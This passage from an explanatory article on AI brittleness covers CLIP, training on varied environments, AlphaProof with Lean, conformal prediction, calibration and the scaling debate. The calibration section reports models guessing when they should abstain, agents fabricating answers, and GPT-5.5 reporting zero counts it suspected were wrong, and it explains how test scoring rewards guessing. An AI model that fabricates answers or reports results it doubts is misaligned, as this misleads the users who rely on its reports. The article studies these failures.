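Finally, a person must be able to step in. Either the system must recognize an unusual case and hand it over, or someone else must be able to stop the system. That person needs facts the system doesn't have and enough time to use them. Waymo's cars in San Francisco could refer cases to a person, but the arrangement couldn't handle an event that affected every car at once. Companies therefore need to plan staffing for the worst day, which costs more than staffing for average demand.

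Human judgment needs some of the same conditions. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only when the environment is regular and the expert has had a chance to learn from feedback. When conditions are new to everyone, a person may also decide badly. But a person can find out a fact that nobody thought to record, such as whether the professor has broken his leg.

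A decision-maker can hand over only part of a job. California let Waymo's driverless cars continue on surface streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong, but closed the freeways to them until the company can show that they respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

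## What makes AI systems less brittle, and how much does each method help?

Training on more varied data has produced the largest measured gains, but mostly on the kinds of variation the training data covers. A logical checker can stop almost all wrong answers, but only for problems people can state precisely. A system can also pass uncertain cases to a person, which works only if it can identify those cases.

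### CLIP and varied pictures

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet. During training, the network had to pick which of 32,768 text snippets belonged with a picture (OpenAI, *CLIP*). To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes the one that CLIP matches more closely to the picture.

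OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network that had trained on ImageNet itself. They were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP did much better when the pictures changed:

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

ImageNetV2's photographs are harder than the originals, but both networks faced the same ones, so the comparison is still fair.

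Researchers call this kind of advantage effective robustness. It measures how far a network is above the line that Miller and colleagues found for earlier networks:

effective robustness = accuracy under new conditions − accuracy the line predicts from the ordinary score

If ResNet-101 is exactly on the line, CLIP's effective robustness is 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 and 39.7 on ObjectNet.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on this text and another on the usual labels. Both networks stayed close to the trend line for earlier networks, so learning from text did not by itself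 improve robustness.

Fang and colleagues also did the reverse, training a network without any language model on about 15 million pictures that were more varied. They used the captions only to find category names by simple word matching. The network did about as well as one trained CLIP-style on the same pictures. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of pictures as the cause of CLIP's robustness, and they concluded that almost all of it came from the variety of the pictures. The text mattered indirectly, because it let OpenAI use pictures that nobody had sorted into categories.

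Varied training data seems to help partly because it includes kinds of pictures that would otherwise be unfamiliar. The internet has plenty of sketches, so CLIP had probably trained on many. CLIP scored 88% on a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI gives these digits as an example of images that CLIP's training data didn't cover. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that adding one style of picture to the training data doesn't always help with new objects in that style.

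OpenAI also showed that training a model for a specific test can raise its score without making it less brittle. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP raised its ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points, but did not improve its average accuracy on seven sets of changed pictures.

### Varied environments for language models

Developers now apply the same idea to language models through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The tasks come from an environment, a program that sets problems and scores the results.

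In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand for tasks such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, and makes them harder once the model gets 90% right at the hardest level it has reached. The researchers set 50 environments aside and trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. The more environments a model trained on, the better it did on the 50 set aside. Because even one environment supplies endless problems, the improvement must have come from the variety of environments, not the number of problems.

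Training on all 400 environments raised one model's average on six standard tests of mathematics, programming and logic by a modest 3.37 points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computation. But every environment had answers a program could check, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks such as creative writing.

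Training in a single environment transfers poorly. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five simulated settings and tested them in all five. These are the changes in score for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Trained in | Same setting, in points | Average of the other four, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
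| Questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points where it had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. Training in the grid world lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that the grid world lists the available actions at every step. The model came to depend on this list, which the shop doesn't provide, much as an image network depends on a shortcut.

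Training on all five settings produced a model that was good at all five, but that doesn't show how it would do in a sixth. Training on two settings was not enough to prevent the damage. A model trained on the crafting game and then the grid world scored 23.0 in the shop, compared with 38.3 after the crafting game alone.

The choice of training environments also matters, and other features matter more than realism. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared models for simulated science experiments better than training on more realistic household chores. It recommends environments that require models to track more information and plan more, with small random changes. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds improved a model's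 performance in mathematics more than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems.

Developers can also vary what goes wrong in training, as Singh and colleagues did with environments that had broken assumptions, or vary the software around the model, as *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra. It supports variety as a method, but we can't use it to estimate how many points a leading model would gain.

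### Pairing a network with a proof checker

Another method uses a logical program to catch the network's mistakes. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this for mathematics by writing its proofs in Lean. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model coupled with AlphaZero, the learning method behind the company's chess and Go programs.

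Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. The system has to find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. If the network proposes k = m × n, Lean rejects the step. If it proposes k = m + n, Lean accepts it and the proof is complete. Longer proofs work in the same way:

1. The system receives a statement written in Lean.
2. The network proposes possible next steps and estimates which are most promising.
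3. Lean applies each step, rejects any that are invalid and reports what remains to be proved.
4. The search continues from the most promising positions until nothing remains or time runs out.
5. During training, the network learns from the proofs it completes, so its later proposals improve.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that AlphaProof trained on roughly 80 million statements that software had translated from ordinary language. Mistranslations probably did little harm in training, since AlphaProof could still practice proving or disproving a mistranslated statement.

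AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. This took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while contestants have nine hours.

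*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems did better, solving all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. Success rates are much lower on open research problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that a successor called AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (9%).

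The network in such a system can still be brittle and may find nothing useful when a problem is unfamiliar. But the user then gets no proof, rather than a wrong one like those OpenAI had to withdraw in October 2026.

### Why the checker needs a formal statement

Lean can check only statements written in Lean, and a small difference in meaning between the original statement and the Lean version can change the problem. For ordinary numbers, a − b + b always equals a. But Lean's standard subtraction for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Someone who translates the formula without accounting for this is asking the system to prove something false.

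Lean can't detect such a mistake, so *AIProver* (2026) uses a separate judge to compare the statement with the original wording. A judge may be a person or another language model, which can make mistakes of its own. *OpenProver* (2026), which describes another Lean-based system, says that translating a proof into Lean is often harder than finding it informally, though this should get easier as the library of existing Lean results grows.

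Outside mathematics, translating a task's requirements into formal logic may be impossible. Cyc's staff spent decades writing everyday knowledge as logic without finishing, and nobody can state in Lean that the prongs on an engagement ring should look finely made. A checker can still help with the parts of an open-ended task that have exact requirements, such as that a payment must not duplicate an earlier one.

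### Conformal prediction

A system that can't check its answer may still be able to abstain when it is uncertain. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a way to decide when to abstain.

Suppose a shop's program sorts customers' messages into billing, delivery and returns by giving each category a probability. The shop wants the correct category to be missing from the program's answer no more than 10% of the time:

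1. Staff label 99 messages that the program did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each message, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct category. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and an error target of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
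4. For a new message, the program keeps every category whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the program keeps every category with a probability of at least 30%. A message that is 90% likely to be about billing goes straight to the billing team. If a message is 50% likely to be about billing and 40% likely to be about delivery, the program keeps both categories and asks a person to choose.

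If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, the categories kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. The message's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This is true however bad the program is, but a worse program keeps more categories and refers more messages to staff.

The 90% is an average over all messages, and the error rate can be higher on those the program handles alone. Suppose the program gives a single category to 800 of 1,000 messages and refers the other 200 to a person, always with the correct category among its suggestions. All 100 permitted errors could then fall among the 800, an error rate of 12.5%. The true overall rate also depends on which 99 messages the staff labeled, and typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one calibration set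 of that size to another.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

The calculation assumes that new messages resemble the calibration cases, which is no longer true after a distribution shift. Suppose the shop begins selling abroad, and half its messages are now from foreign customers asking about things like customs forms. If the correct category scores above the cut-off, and is therefore missed, for 40% of foreign messages and 10% of domestic ones, the program misses it for 25% of all messages. The program's confidence scores may not fall, so it won't necessarily refer more messages to staff.

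The shop can restore the guarantee by labeling a fresh sample and calculating a new cut-off, much as each hospital needs its own threshold for Epic's sepsis model. If only the mix of messages has changed, the shop can instead give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, a method Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. This method fails if the right answers have changed or if none of the old cases resemble the new ones.

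Conformal prediction also needs a list of possible answers, which an open-ended task doesn't have. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted it to language models by removing the least certain claims from an answer until the rest met an error target. The user gets a vaguer but more reliable answer. The error guarantee still requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions.

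### Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

AI models can estimate to some extent whether their answers are right, but many still guess when they should abstain. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To abstain well, it must also generally give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

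Training a model to be helpful can worsen its calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points before this training and 7.4 points afterward.

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual scoring of tests encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model should always guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to gain

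p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. To make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure, for example, the test should deduct 3 points for each mistake.

OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much this matters:

| Result | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
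| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but when 1 point is deducted for each mistake, it scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Although GPT-5-thinking-mini was more cautious, it was still wrong on 54% of the questions it attempted, so it should have declined more often.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that had no answer or left out necessary information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining from answering.

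Evidence from 2026 also shows agents guessing. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify their small agents' errors. In the search-engine setting, more than a fifth of the errors were guessing or fabrication, whether or not the agents had trained in that setting. GPT-5.5, a leading model, suspected that its counts of zero were wrong but reported them anyway.

Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that AI systems lack a sense of when to be confident. This is a fair description of o4-mini, but too strong for a model that declined half of a set of hard questions.

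### Will larger models solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about whether more data and computation will be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as quoted in The Yale Review. He expects fixing this to take new research, not just larger versions of existing systems. He does think language models learn more than surface patterns, though, and in 2023 he argued that predicting text teaches them a model of the world.

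Two other critics object more to the design itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples. He wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols.

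On the other side, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems with built-in human knowledge. People who share this view expect failures to keep shrinking as developers scale up training and reasoning, and can cite the pace of recent gains, such as those on ARC-AGI-3.

Some of the predictions have been tested:

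- In January 2022, LeCun said that no text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023, so this prediction was wrong.
- LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning also wrote in 2022 that a system trained "on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. This is now hard to test, because the leading models also train on images and through practice in environments.
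- In 2022, Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and translating arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The deadline is three years away. An AI agent has helped two experts formalize an advanced theorem, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, but that is well short of arbitrary proofs.
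- OpenAI researchers predicted in 2020 that a language model's loss would keep falling in a regular way as its size, data and computation grew. OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller models. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, so this success says little about brittleness.

Sutskever's claim is the most relevant to brittleness, and the evidence on it is mixed. Xi and colleagues' small models behaved as he describes, improving far more on the tasks they had trained on than on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against his claim, unless the model had already trained on similar games.

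Both sides can also claim some of the same successes. AlphaProof combines a network with explicit logic, as Marcus recommends. Astra used rule-based programs to help it play, which also fits Marcus's view, but it wrote them itself, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. *CLIMP* (2026) offers some evidence that design matters. Its new type of image network beat a version of CLIP trained on 167 times as much data, but on only one of five sets of changed pictures, and the training data differed in content as well as size.

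A fairer test would measure whether the gap between scores on original and changed tasks shrinks as models grow, using models that weren't trained for the test. Singh and colleagues' results are a start because GPT-5.5 lost fewer points than the seven-model average on all three collections of changed tasks, which fits the view that better models are less brittle. But the researchers had also used GPT-5.5 to help select the tasks, and it still lost more than 20 points on two of the collections.
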